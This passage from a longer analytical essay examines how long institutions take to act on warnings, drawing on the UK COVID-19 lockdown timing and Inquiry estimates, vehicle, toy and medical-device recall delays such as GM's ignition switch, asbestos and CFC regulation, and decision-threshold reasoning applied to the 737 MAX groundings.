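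Taiwan's advantage was only partly speed. It had rebuilt its epidemic controls after the SARS outbreak of 2003, so officials in 2020 had a plan and the legal powers to carry it out. Britain lacked Taiwan's tracing capacity and its habit of treating reports from China with suspicion. Ferguson himself thought British attempts at containment never had a significant chance of keeping the virus out.

### Two weeks behind the epidemic

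Until 25 February, British laboratories tested mainly people who had recently been to a listed region or had met a confirmed case. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, noted in its minutes of 11 February that all eight confirmed patients had caught the virus overseas. Ferguson considered this uninformative, because laboratories following those rules could hardly have found anyone else. Ten days later he urged Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, to assume that the virus was already spreading in the country unless surveillance could show otherwise.

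The first definite evidence of such spread came between 29 February and 4 March, when a new sampling scheme in selected GP surgeries and intensive care units found four infected patients with no link to travel. Officials expected the scheme to test about 300 samples in its first week. That is around 2% of the tests Britain ran in the week of 2 March, so a shortage of tests did not justify starting so late. Starting much earlier might have achieved little, though, because a small sample will usually miss an infection that few people have.

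On 6 March the data sent to modellers listed three hospital patients whose infections had no link to travel. By 21 March hospitals were reporting 2,156 COVID-19 patients. According to Ferguson, the epidemic grew about 16-fold between those dates, so the remaining factor of 45 in the increase came from finding patients the earlier system had missed. He estimates that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than the data of 11 March indicated.

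Ferguson and John Edmunds, another modeller on SAGE, used deaths to make a rough estimate of infections. If 1% of infected people die, each death implies 100 infections about two weeks earlier. They assumed tenfold growth over those two weeks, so each death implied around 1,000 current infections. On 10 March, SAGE used this reasoning to estimate that Britain might have 5,000 to 10,000 cases. Ferguson now thinks that range was almost certainly too low, because hospitals had probably missed many of the early deaths.

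Better data would not have removed every obstacle. According to the BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, the Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March but that scientists did not advise abandoning it, because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. Whitty also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up containment and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic, an approach the Inquiry called wrong.

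By the time the hospital data improved, little time was left to act. On 20 March Ferguson calculated that London's hospitals would exceed their emergency capacity within two weeks. Patients typically arrived at hospital about nine days after infection, so even a perfectly effective lockdown could not reduce admissions for the first nine of those 14 days. That left about five days to act, and the government ordered the lockdown after three. Ferguson believes the London forecast was pivotal.

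By the autumn of 2020 governments had far better data than in the first months of the pandemic, but they still acted late. In Wales, ministers received advice on 5 October that further restrictions were needed, but their two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October. Poor surveillance cannot explain those 18 days, because ministers already had the warning.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

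In November 2025 the Inquiry published its second report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. The chair, the retired judge Hallett, described the response of Britain's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". In her view the warning signs were clear once scientists knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing far more serious illness in China than officials had reported. She said a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000.

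That number comes from a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, a team that included Ferguson. They simulated the spread of the virus in each of England's seven health service regions, with separate treatment of care homes, hospitals and the wider community. They fitted the model to records of deaths, tests, hospital admissions and antibodies in blood donors. Then they ran it again with different lockdown dates:

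| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March, as happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Acting a week earlier cuts deaths by 47%, well short of the 75% that a factor of four implies. In his evidence, Ferguson put the reduction at 48% for deaths up to the end of November, and said it was not larger because a smaller spring epidemic would have allowed the autumn wave to grow slightly faster. That cannot explain the 47% figure, which only counts deaths up to 1 July.

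In the model, both the voluntary measures and the lockdown began a week earlier, as Ferguson confirmed to Britain's statistics regulator. The change in people's behaviour after the advice of 16 March is therefore not a good explanation. It would have been if only the lockdown had been moved, because the lockdown would then have replaced a week in which voluntary restraint was already slowing growth, and the saving would have been smaller.

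The scenario with a later lockdown offers a clue. If all deaths scaled with the size of the epidemic, moving the lockdown by a week would change the total by about the same factor in both directions. In fact the model divides deaths by 1.9 for an earlier lockdown and multiplies them by 2.7 for a later one. Suppose that some deaths, F, would have occurred whichever of the three dates the government chose, and that the others, V, grow by a factor k with each week of delay:

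F + V/k = 25,600
F + V = 48,600
F + kV = 132,800

The solution is k = 3.7, with F at about 17,000 and V at about 31,600. Three equations with three unknowns can nearly always be solved, so the fit alone proves nothing. But a weekly factor of 3.7 corresponds to a doubling time of 3.7 days, very close to Ferguson's estimates from other data. Most deaths in the model seem to have followed the simple rule, while about a third barely depended on the date.

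Care homes probably account for much of that third. They had 28% of England's COVID-19 deaths by 1 August, and in the model, infections there kept rising after lockdown while falling elsewhere. Knock and colleagues found that halving residents' contact with the general population would not have changed care home deaths much, because staff and residents can't avoid close contact once the virus is inside a home. This reconstruction is rough, since a smaller epidemic would surely have reached fewer homes and the ranges around all three totals are wide.

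The Inquiry's summary left out that uncertainty and said that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter of February 2026, objected that this wording overstated confidence in the result. The regulator also pointed out that the summary attributed the 23,000 fewer deaths to an earlier lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive, but maintained that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses that the lockdown should have come a week earlier.

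The regulator was right on both points, and the second matters more for measuring delay. The 23,000 is the number of lives lost by starting the entire response, including the advice to stay apart, a week late. A legal order alone would not necessarily have saved that many.

### Other models and other countries

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found a larger effect with a much simpler model based directly on the growth in confirmed cases in England. They estimated that cases grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day at first, 1.06 after the voluntary measures and 0.96 after the lockdown. Introducing both sets of measures a week earlier would have reduced cases by 74%, almost exactly the factor of four, and prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June. They assumed a fixed ratio of deaths to cases, so care home deaths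 fell as steeply as all the others. That assumption is doubtful, so 23,000 is the better estimate of deaths prevented.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman modelled transmission within and between US counties, using commuting data, and fitted the model to reported cases and deaths. They then simulated imposing the same restrictions earlier. Arnold and colleagues report that, in these simulations, acting one week earlier would have prevented 54% of reported deaths up to 3 May 2020, and acting two weeks earlier 89%.

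In Germany the virus initially spread even faster. Dehning and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, estimated a spreading rate of 0.41 a day and a recovery rate of 0.12. The difference, 0.29 a day, gives a doubling time of 2.4 days, so five days of delay should multiply infections by about four. They simulated strict distancing starting five days earlier or later, and the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports that this changed total cases by a factor of three or more.

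These models give the same direction and roughly the same size for the effect, but they are not independent tests of it, because they all assume that measures would have worked equally well at an earlier date. People may have complied in late March partly because they had seen the news from Italian hospitals and knew that deaths were rising at home. Fewer of them might have followed the same instructions a week earlier.

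### Orders, voluntary caution and the price of lockdown

Critics also doubt that lockdowns made much difference. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) called the Inquiry's estimate "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. It also cited a comparison in which countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths.

Country comparisons like this can mislead because governments often act sooner when their outbreak is worse, which can hide the benefit of acting. But there is some support for the critics' view of legal orders. Sweden relied mostly on recommendations, and Ferguson's team found that Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as people in many other European countries, although Sweden took longer than Britain or Denmark to stop the epidemic growing. *Estimating time-dependent contact* found that earlier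 lockdowns in the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland would have reduced hospital admissions in most scenarios, but the result for moving the second lockdown forward by a week was inconclusive. People there had already been cutting their contacts before the second lockdown began.

Legal orders can therefore have a small average effect even when delay does great harm. The number of infections depends on when people reduce their contacts enough to stop the growth, whether or not the law requires it. If most people would have stayed at home anyway, the order itself saved few lives, but a week's delay in staying at home still multiplied infections by three or four.

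Lockdown also did serious harm, which none of the death estimates include. Hallett lists damage to the economy, disrupted childhoods, delayed diagnosis of other illnesses and worse mental health. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry nevertheless rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It found that by then they had clear advice that loss of life would be unacceptable without a lockdown, and that their own earlier failure to act had put them in that position.

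The models suggest that acting earlier would have meant less lockdown, which weakens these costs as an argument for waiting. Arnold and colleagues estimated that if England had started a week earlier, it could have reached the infection level of 1 June after 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69. According to Ferguson, a government that acts earlier can also use somewhat milder measures without more deaths, provided that they are strong enough to make infections fall.

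Hallett also thought that if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter and, "conceivably", unnecessary. The evidence that it could have been shorter is stronger than the evidence that it could have been avoided. Growth rates estimated by Arnold and colleagues imply that the voluntary measures lengthened the doubling time from less than four days to about 12, but cases were still rising. Knock and colleagues also found that only national lockdowns consistently made the epidemic shrink. But the voluntary measures had only a week to work before the lockdown replaced them, and people might have become more cautious with time.

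Measures that only slow an epidemic still reduce the harm done by waiting for evidence. If infections double every 3.6 days, they grow about 15-fold in the two weeks a government might spend finding out whether its advice is working. If they double every 12 days, they grow by a factor of just over two. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* describes the early COVID-19 epidemic as one with "effectively no time to learn" before a decision. Early, mild restrictions could have given Britain some of that time. The government could have lifted them with only modest harm done if the epidemic had never come, as happened with swine flu in 1976 after the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people.

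## Comparing many cases: recalls of cars, medical devices and consumer goods

The 737 MAX crashes and the COVID-19 pandemic were exceptional events, so neither shows how long institutions usually take to act. Measuring the usual delay requires many cases timed in the same way. Product recalls work well because they are frequent, each begins on a definite date, and manufacturers in some industries must explain to a regulator what led to them.

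### How long car makers take to decide

Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, assembled data on 2,120 recalls that 27 car makers began in the United States between 2009 and 2018. They used each manufacturer's account to record when it became aware of the problem, when it decided on a recall and what happened in between. A senior official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, told them the agency did not have this information in a form it could analyse.

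The average delay before a recall decision was 465 days, or about 15 months, according to *Journalists and social media users are key drivers behind product recall decisions* (Astvansh, 2024). Manufacturers then have 60 days to tell owners about the final remedy, or to send an interim notice if they don't have one yet. NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) shows that a remedy was available within two months for 79% of recalls between 2021 and 2025, and took over a year for only 1%. For most recalls, a remedy becomes available much sooner after the decision than the decision itself took, although each car stays dangerous until its owner brings it in.

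The average makes car makers look slower than they typically are, because a few very long delays pull it up. The spread shows how much. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, linked the recalls in the earlier data to NHTSA's defect investigations. For the linked recalls the mean delay was 579 days and the standard deviation, which measures spread, was 646 days. When the standard deviation of a waiting time exceeds its mean, some of the waits must be very long. If the delays follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits waiting times, then

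median = mean / √(1 + (standard deviation / mean)²) = 579 / 1.50 = about 390 days

The formula is only a rough guide. NHTSA's own investigations lasted a mean of 320 days, with a standard deviation of 282. The formula estimates their median at 240 days, but the true median is 212. If the times for all 2,120 recalls are spread out in the same proportion, their median is about 310 days, so at least half took less than a year.

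The linked recalls took 114 days longer on average than the full set. This does not show that investigations slow companies down, because NHTSA is more likely to investigate when a company has already been slow or when the defect is hard to identify, and either would lengthen the delay.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, after one of the longest delays on record, General Motors (GM) started recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars, about 2.6 million in all. A weak part in the ignition switch produced too little tension to hold the key firmly, so a shake could turn the key out of position while the car was moving (NPR, 2014). The engine then shut off, and the air bags would not inflate in a crash.

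GM acknowledged that some of its engineers knew of the ignition switch problem as early as 2001, according to the International Business Times. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it although he knew it fell short of GM's specification. In 2004 a Cobalt stalled on a GM test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob. Customers began reporting the same thing that year, according to the opening statement in the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *GM Ignition Switch Recall*.

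CBS News' *Engineer's "switch from hell" began GM recall woes* reported that by then the part was nicknamed "the switch from hell" inside the company, but that nobody treated it as a safety problem. Engineers knew that the cars stalled but did not connect the stalling to the air bags.

In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a better switch but left the part number unchanged, so anyone comparing older and newer cars would have assumed they had the same switch. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* says this misled GM's investigators and helped keep the fault unnoticed for years. Some GM staff understood the danger by 2012, but the internal investigation ran until late 2013. According to Thompson (2014), the investigation's leader also missed reports of deaths that might have pointed to the same fault in another model, the Saturn Ion. GM noticed the Ion's fault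 only after it had recalled the Cobalt.

GM decided on the recall on 31 January 2014. Mary Barra, the chief executive, learned of the switch's dangers only afterwards, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. GM at first admitted to at least 13 deaths and more than 50 crashes. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

NHTSA also had evidence. According to BTW Media, it held complaints, crash investigations and a state trooper's analysis, but failed to act as the second line of detection it was supposed to be. It had some excuse for missing a pattern in the complaints, since owners mostly complain to the manufacturer. Damavandi and Astvansh found that by the time NHTSA opens an investigation, the manufacturer has received 222 complaints on average and the agency 44. Its failure to act on the crash investigations is harder to excuse,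 because they were its own evidence of what had happened to particular cars.

GM's delay was 12 to 13 years counted from 2001, nine to ten counted from the test-track stall, and one to two counted from 2012. Anton Valukas, the former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, put it at 11 years, which implies a start in about 2003. Nearly all of the delay was recognition time. Engineers accepted early on that the switch was bad, and even gave it a nickname, but recognition requires accepting that it could hurt someone.

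A delay of 12 to 13 years is about 4,600 days, ten times the average for car recalls. One such delay raises the mean by about two days in a sample of 2,120 recalls, but by about 210 days in a sample of 20, which could easily make an ordinary company look negligent. The median would hardly change in either sample.

Recall data collected in December 2013 would not have included GM's ignition switch, because GM had not yet recalled it. By then, GM had delayed for about 12 years.

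### Cases that are still open

Leaving out cases that are still open can make institutions look much faster than they are. Suppose a company learns of seven faults on the same day, and a researcher collects the data a year later. By then the company has corrected four of them, after 60, 120, 180 and 240 days. It will correct the other three after 400, 500 and 600 days, but nobody knows that yet.

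If the researcher averages only the corrected faults, the delay is

(60 + 120 + 180 + 240) / 4 = 150 days

The true average is

(60 + 120 + 180 + 240 + 400 + 500 + 600) / 7 = 300 days

Leaving out the three censored cases has halved the apparent delay. Without waiting for those cases to end, the researcher can count each as 365 days, the time it has already lasted. This gives an average of 242 days, and the true average cannot be lower. The median of the seven delays is the fourth-shortest, 240 days, and it will stay the same however long the remaining three faults take to correct. If the company had corrected only three faults by the end of the year, the researcher would know only that the median was more than 365 days.

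Companies discover faults at different times, so some faults have had years to be corrected and others only weeks. Statisticians usually handle this with the Kaplan–Meier method. They start with every case open, and each time one ends, they multiply the share still open by the fraction of cases under observation that did not end. A case still open at the cut-off, 100 days after the company discovered the fault, counts as open for those 100 days and then leaves the calculation, so statisticians don't have to discard it or treat it as ended.

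NHTSA's investigations are a real example of the problem. Damavandi and Astvansh collected documents on 628 investigations that the agency opened between January 2009 and May 2021, and 73 of them were still open at the end of that period. The average length of 320 days covers only closed investigations. Some of the 73 were recent, but the agency had opened only 64 investigations since the start of 2019, so at least nine had been open for 29 months or longer, almost three times the average.

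### Cases that never become recalls

A sample of recalls also leaves out cases that never end in a recall, and waiting longer does not solve this problem. Of the 577 investigations that NHTSA closed in the same period, 268 led to no recall. Some were presumably false alarms, but others may have involved a real defect that the agency could not prove. The average delay therefore excludes the worst cases, in which a company never corrects a dangerous product.

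This limits even sophisticated methods. In *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, Ni and Huang (2018) timed recalls by the six largest sellers of passenger cars in the United States from 2000 to 2012. They used event history analysis, a family of methods that estimates how likely a wait is to end at each moment, given that it has lasted so far. These methods can include waits that have not yet ended, but Ni and Huang took their cases from manufacturers' recall reports, so every wait in their sample had ended in a recall.

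Their comparisons between recalls are still useful. The time from discovery to recall was longer when the first report came from outside the company, when the fault lay in a supplier's part or in the design, and when more models were involved. Companies with more past recalls were faster. These factors distinguish slow recalls from quick ones, but they may not explain why some faults never lead to a recall.

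According to its files, NHTSA took a median of 567 days after the first complaint to open an investigation, and a mean of 937. The longest delay was nearly 16 years. The agency opened seven investigations before the first complaint on record, which can happen when a manufacturer's data show an unusual number of warranty claims.

Damavandi and Astvansh's summary table gives a second mean for that interval, 1,735 days, probably because it counts an investigation once for every complaint attached to it, which gives more weight to investigations with many complaints. The table's average of 471 listed complaints per investigation fits this explanation, since 16,985 complaints across 628 investigations is only 27 each. Both means are valid, but 937 days is the average across investigations and 1,735 days is the average across complaints.

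Adding the regulator's time to the company's would count some days twice, because their work overlapped. In 290 of the closed investigations, the manufacturer had begun a recall before NHTSA closed its file. NHTSA usually closed these files because it no longer needed to press for a recall.

### Different start dates

The average delay before a recall varies widely depending on which event researchers count from. In *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, Jia (2024) measured the delay for 991 American car recalls between 1993 and 2019, counting from the first consumer complaint made to NHTSA. The mean was 1,096 days, more than twice the figure counted from when companies became aware of the problem. The standard deviation was 1,168 days, and the longest delay was 7,287 days, almost 20 years.

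Complaint dates have an advantage because the company cannot choose them. But two errors make the average delay look longer in Jia's data. Jia matched complaints to recalls by make, model, model year and component, so the first complaint about a car's brakes may concern a different fault from the one that led to the recall, and then the count starts too early. Jia also had to leave out recalls with no matching complaint. Those would include many in which the company found the defect before any customer did, which are probably among the fastest recalls.

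The delay also correlates with the age of the model (0.86 in Jia's data). This is partly arithmetic, since a car that has been on sale for two years can hardly have a ten-year-old complaint. A company that sells mostly new models will seem quick to act for that reason alone.

Hora, Bapuji and Roth started the count even earlier, from the first sale, in their study of 528 American toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008. According to strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, 62% of the recalls were preventive, meaning that the firm acted before anyone reported an injury or damage. These came about 750 days after the toy went on sale, 150 days later than recalls that followed harm. Toys with design flaws took about 130 days longer to recall than toys with manufacturing faults such as lead paint.

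The researchers suggested that firms might be putting off preventive recalls to protect their market value. The data cannot show this because they count from the first sale. That is a good measure of how long children were exposed to a toy, but it includes the time before anybody knew of the hazard. If a firm discovers a loose magnet 740 days after launch and recalls the toy ten days later, its delay is recorded as 750 days. An injury also tends to reveal a hazard early, which could explain the gap even if firms did not hesitate.

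Hora, Bapuji and Roth had little choice, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees toys and household goods, does not collect the dates on which companies learn of defects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however, requires makers of medical products to give a "Defect Awareness Date" when they announce a recall. Mills, a researcher quoted by Carrier Management (2022), puts the average time from that date to the recall at about 90 days. Astvansh gives 136 days for health care manufacturers.

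| Recalls | Count starts at | Average time to recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical products | Awareness date stated by the firm | About 90 or 136 days | Carrier Management; Astvansh |
| 2,120 car recalls | Awareness date from the firm's account | 465 days | Astvansh |
| Car recalls linked to NHTSA investigations | Awareness date from the firm's account | 579 days | Damavandi and Astvansh |
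| 528 toy recalls | First sale | About 750 days if preventive, 600 if after harm | strategy+business |
| 991 car recalls | First consumer complaint | 1,096 days | Jia |

The counts for toy firms and car makers start at different events, so the table does not show that toy firms respond more slowly. The comparison between cars and medical products is fairer, and the gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from the products and how much from the regulators.

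Companies supply the dates used to measure these delays. If a firm learned of a defect 300 days before its stated awareness date and recalled the product 90 days after it, the firm will appear to have taken 90 days instead of 390. Firms have reasons to prefer the shorter figure. *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* (Xie, 2021) found that some also have reasons to delay a recall, such as large debts about to fall due. NHTSA does not require a single awareness date, according to the Mendoza School of Business, so researchers have to work it out from each company's narrative.

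Checking those narratives takes a lot of work. Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 people and went through 41 million documents to establish who at GM and its suppliers knew what, and when, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. Nobody could do that for 2,120 recalls, so the average of 465 days is best read as a lower estimate of how long car makers had the warnings, at least for defects that eventually led to a recall.

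### Late reports about medical devices

A regulator can't act on a warning until it receives it, and warnings about medical devices often come from the manufacturer. American law gives manufacturers 30 days to tell the FDA after they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined how well manufacturers met this deadline. For about 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and December 2022, it compared the date the manufacturer said it was notified with the date the FDA received the report.

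| Time from notification to report | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the journal publisher's summary, says that manufacturers missed the deadline for over 1.2 million reports, but that total includes 685,094 without a usable date, some of which may have been on time. Only about 600,000 were demonstrably late. The share of late reports is between 13.5%, if all the undated ones were on time, and 29%, if all were late. Among reports with valid dates, it was 16%.

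Most device reports reach the FDA promptly, but the late ones tend to be very late. Two-thirds of the reports known to be late were more than six months old when the FDA received them. In car recalls, by contrast, long delays are common. The median delay for device reports is within the legal limit and doesn't reveal the late reports, so a regulator looking for hidden hazards should look at the longest delays instead.

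The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of devices and 6.9% for the lowest. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the overall percentage is a poor guide to how often a typical manufacturer reports late. Infusion pumps and glucose monitors were among the devices with the most late reports.

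Everhart told AHCJ, an association of health journalists, that late reports tend to arrive in bunches, many from one manufacturer in a single month. He said manufacturers might be holding back the information, though "maybe not in a nefarious way". Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps and had the most late reports, said that after an inspection in March 2020 it reviewed 2 million service records dating back to 2018 and reported the events it found. This is consistent with the bunching. The company said the resulting reports were not delayed reports of customer complaints.

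Whether such reports are late depends on when the company is considered to have become aware of the problem. If a technician wrote down a fault in 2018 and a reviewer read the note in 2020, one can argue for either date. The earlier date is better for measuring delay, because the company had the warning from then on, and failing to read one's own records is a common cause of delay. But the FDA relies on the date the manufacturer enters, so a company that enters 2020 appears punctual even though it had the warning for two years.

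Everhart and colleagues could not tell why the reports were late or whether the lateness hurt anyone. Their measure starts when the manufacturer heard about an event, so the full delay between the event and the FDA receiving the report was longer than these figures.

### Hazards that took decades

The longest recall delays are short compared with those for some industrial materials and chemicals. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists on particular hazards dated the first warnings and examined how people had used or ignored them. The histories of two of these hazards, asbestos and the gases that damage the ozone layer, differ greatly.

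In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. The government had no large study of the workers until 1930, when two of its inspectors found scarred lungs in about a quarter of those they examined. Regulations to control the dust followed in 1931, but covered only parts of the manufacturing industry and left out many people who worked with the finished material, such as pipe insulators. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999.

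If the 1931 asbestos regulations count as the first effective action, the delay was 33 years. Counting them that way has some merit for workers in the factories they covered, whose exposure fell. For everyone else, the regulations were at most an interim measure, and the delay until the last ban was 101 years. If the 1930 study marks the point when the government recognized the danger, recognition took about 32 of those years. The other 69 passed after the government had good evidence that asbestos dust was dangerous. Even the ban did not fully correct the problem, since much of the asbestos is still in buildings.

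Governments acted much sooner on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. Industrial countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs by 1996.

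The international decision came 13 years after the warning, and most production ended 22 years after it. The delay is longer if measured until the danger is over, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and the ozone layer is still recovering. Repairing a recalled car removes the hazard, but a lasting pollutant continues to do harm after its source is stopped, so comparisons between hazards need to use the same endpoint.

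Neither case can be used to estimate how long governments normally take to act on environmental warnings. The European Environment Agency chose hazards that turned out to be real, and a second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), sets out to illustrate the damage that neglecting precaution can do. Warnings that proved mistaken, and hazards that governments dealt with quickly and then forgot, are less likely to appear in such a collection. The specialists also knew the outcome of each case when they looked for its first warning. Deane's report stands out in hindsight, but in 1898 it was one of many about dusty trades, and an official would have needed some way to tell which to act on first.

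## Deciding whether an institution waited too long

Officials cannot act on every warning, because closing a factory or grounding an aircraft is expensive even when the hazard turns out not to exist. A long delay is therefore a mistake only if the evidence became strong enough during the delay to justify that expense. To judge this, a reviewer has to decide how strong the evidence needed to be and estimate how soon it could have become that strong.

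### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a hazard is real. Acting against a real hazard brings a net benefit B, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of acting. Acting against a hazard that isn't real wastes C. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used this kind of reasoning to work out when to treat and when to test first.

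Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, invented a case with convenient numbers. A city has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes in winter. No boats pass in those months, so the bridge needs no operator, but ice or a loose barge could jam underneath it and flood the banks. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a winter, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. B is therefore $900,000, C is $100,000, and the threshold is

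100,000 / (900,000 + 100,000) = 10%

If the chance of a flood is 9% a year, the city should do without the operator, even though it can then expect a flood about one winter in eleven. A flood would not prove that the decision was wrong.

The probability at which acting becomes worthwhile exceeds 50% only if a needless action does more harm than a justified one does good. For most serious hazards the good is much larger than the harm, so an institution that waits until a hazard is more likely than not has usually waited too long.

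### How long an ideal observer has to wait

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a way to stop collecting evidence as soon as there is enough of it. In his sequential test, an observer keeps a running ratio of how well two explanations fit the data. Each new observation multiplies the ratio by how much more likely that observation is under one explanation than under the other. The observer stops and acts if the ratio rises above an upper limit, or stops and dismisses the warning if it falls below a lower one. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Multiplying the ratio by the odds before any evidence came in gives the current odds that the hazard is real.

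Suppose a normal airliner has 0.2 fatal crashes per million flights and one with a serious design defect has 4. The lower rate is realistic. Claims Journal (2020) reported 0.18 fatal accidents per million flights for large passenger aircraft in 2019. AirlineRatings' *How safe is the Boeing 737?* gives 0.18 hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair) per million flights for the 737 generation before the MAX.

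A crash is 20 times as likely on a defective aircraft, so each crash multiplies the odds of a defect by 20. Safe flights count the other way, and each million flights divides the odds by e^3.8, or about 45. After k crashes in n million flights,

odds of a defect = prior odds × 20^k × e^(−3.8n)

If 1 new aircraft type in 100 has such a defect, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A single crash can then raise the probability to at most 17%, and it reaches 17% only if the crash happens on the first flight.

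Estimates of how many flights the 737 MAX had made by its second crash differ. KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported 650,000, while AirlineRatings' loss rate of 7.21 per million flights implies about 277,000. Based on Boeing's deliveries, the first figure would mean nearly seven flights a day for every aircraft and the second about three, so the true number is probably closer to 277,000. If each aircraft flew equally often throughout, about 57% of the flights came before the first crash.

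| Flights by the second crash | Probability of a defect after the first crash | Just before the second crash | After the second crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277,000 | 10% | 7% | 59% |
| 650,000 | 5% | 2% | 25% |

An ideal observer who only counted crashes would have thought the MAX was probably sound after the first crash, and would have been far from certain that it was defective after the second. The assumed rate of 4 crashes per million doesn't explain this, because even the rate that best fits the record raises the final probabilities of a defect to only 65% and 27%. The prior matters more. If 1 in 10 new types were defective, those probabilities would be 94% and 79%.

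An observer who initially gives a 1% chance that the aircraft is defective needs even longer to become 90% sure. The logarithm of the odds must rise by 6.8, and every million flights by a defective aircraft adds 4 × ln 20 − 3.8 = 8.2 on average. The observer therefore needs at least 830,000 flights on average, during which a defective aircraft would crash about three times.

However, a regulator doesn't need to be 90% sure of a defect before acting. After the first crash, the odds of a defect were between 1 to 20 and 1 to 9. On those odds alone, the FAA should have grounded the MAX immediately if the harm from a needless grounding was less than a twentieth of the benefit of a justified one, and let it fly if the harm was more than a ninth of that benefit.

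### Knowing the cause

Crash counts leave out the cause of each crash, which can be stronger evidence of a defect than another crash. Suppose that investigators would find the aircraft's own software forcing the nose down in 9 out of 10 crashes of a defective type, but in only 1 out of 50 crashes of a sound one. These proportions are invented, but the large difference between them is plausible. Such a finding multiplies the odds of a defect by 45. After one crash, it raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 83%, or from 5% to 69% on the higher number of flights. Both results are higher than the probability after two unexplained crashes, and reaching them doesn't require waiting for another accident.

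Knowing the mechanism let FAA staff forecast 15 fatal accidents after seeing only one, in an analysis that FlightGlobal reported. It can also show that an aircraft was not at fault, as when investigators traced the 1979 DC-10 crash to faulty maintenance.

An FAA representative said that after the Lion Air crash it was "clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed" in the MAX, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. The agency expected its instructions to pilots to control the risk until Boeing's new software arrived. It had to estimate the chance that those instructions would fail before then, which was about 3% through July 2019 on its staff's figures. At 3%, letting the aircraft fly was right only if the harm from a needless grounding would have exceeded about one thirty-third of the net benefit of preventing a crash.

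The representative also said that such analyses often overstate the danger. If so, the case for flying was stronger than the 3% estimate suggests. But an agency that believes its estimates are too high should measure by how much, and the FAA lacked the pilot data to do that.

### Swine flu in 1976

In 1976 the United States acted quickly on a warning of a flu pandemic that never came. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, describes the case. In late January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. They had a new strain of flu that resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. On 24 March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

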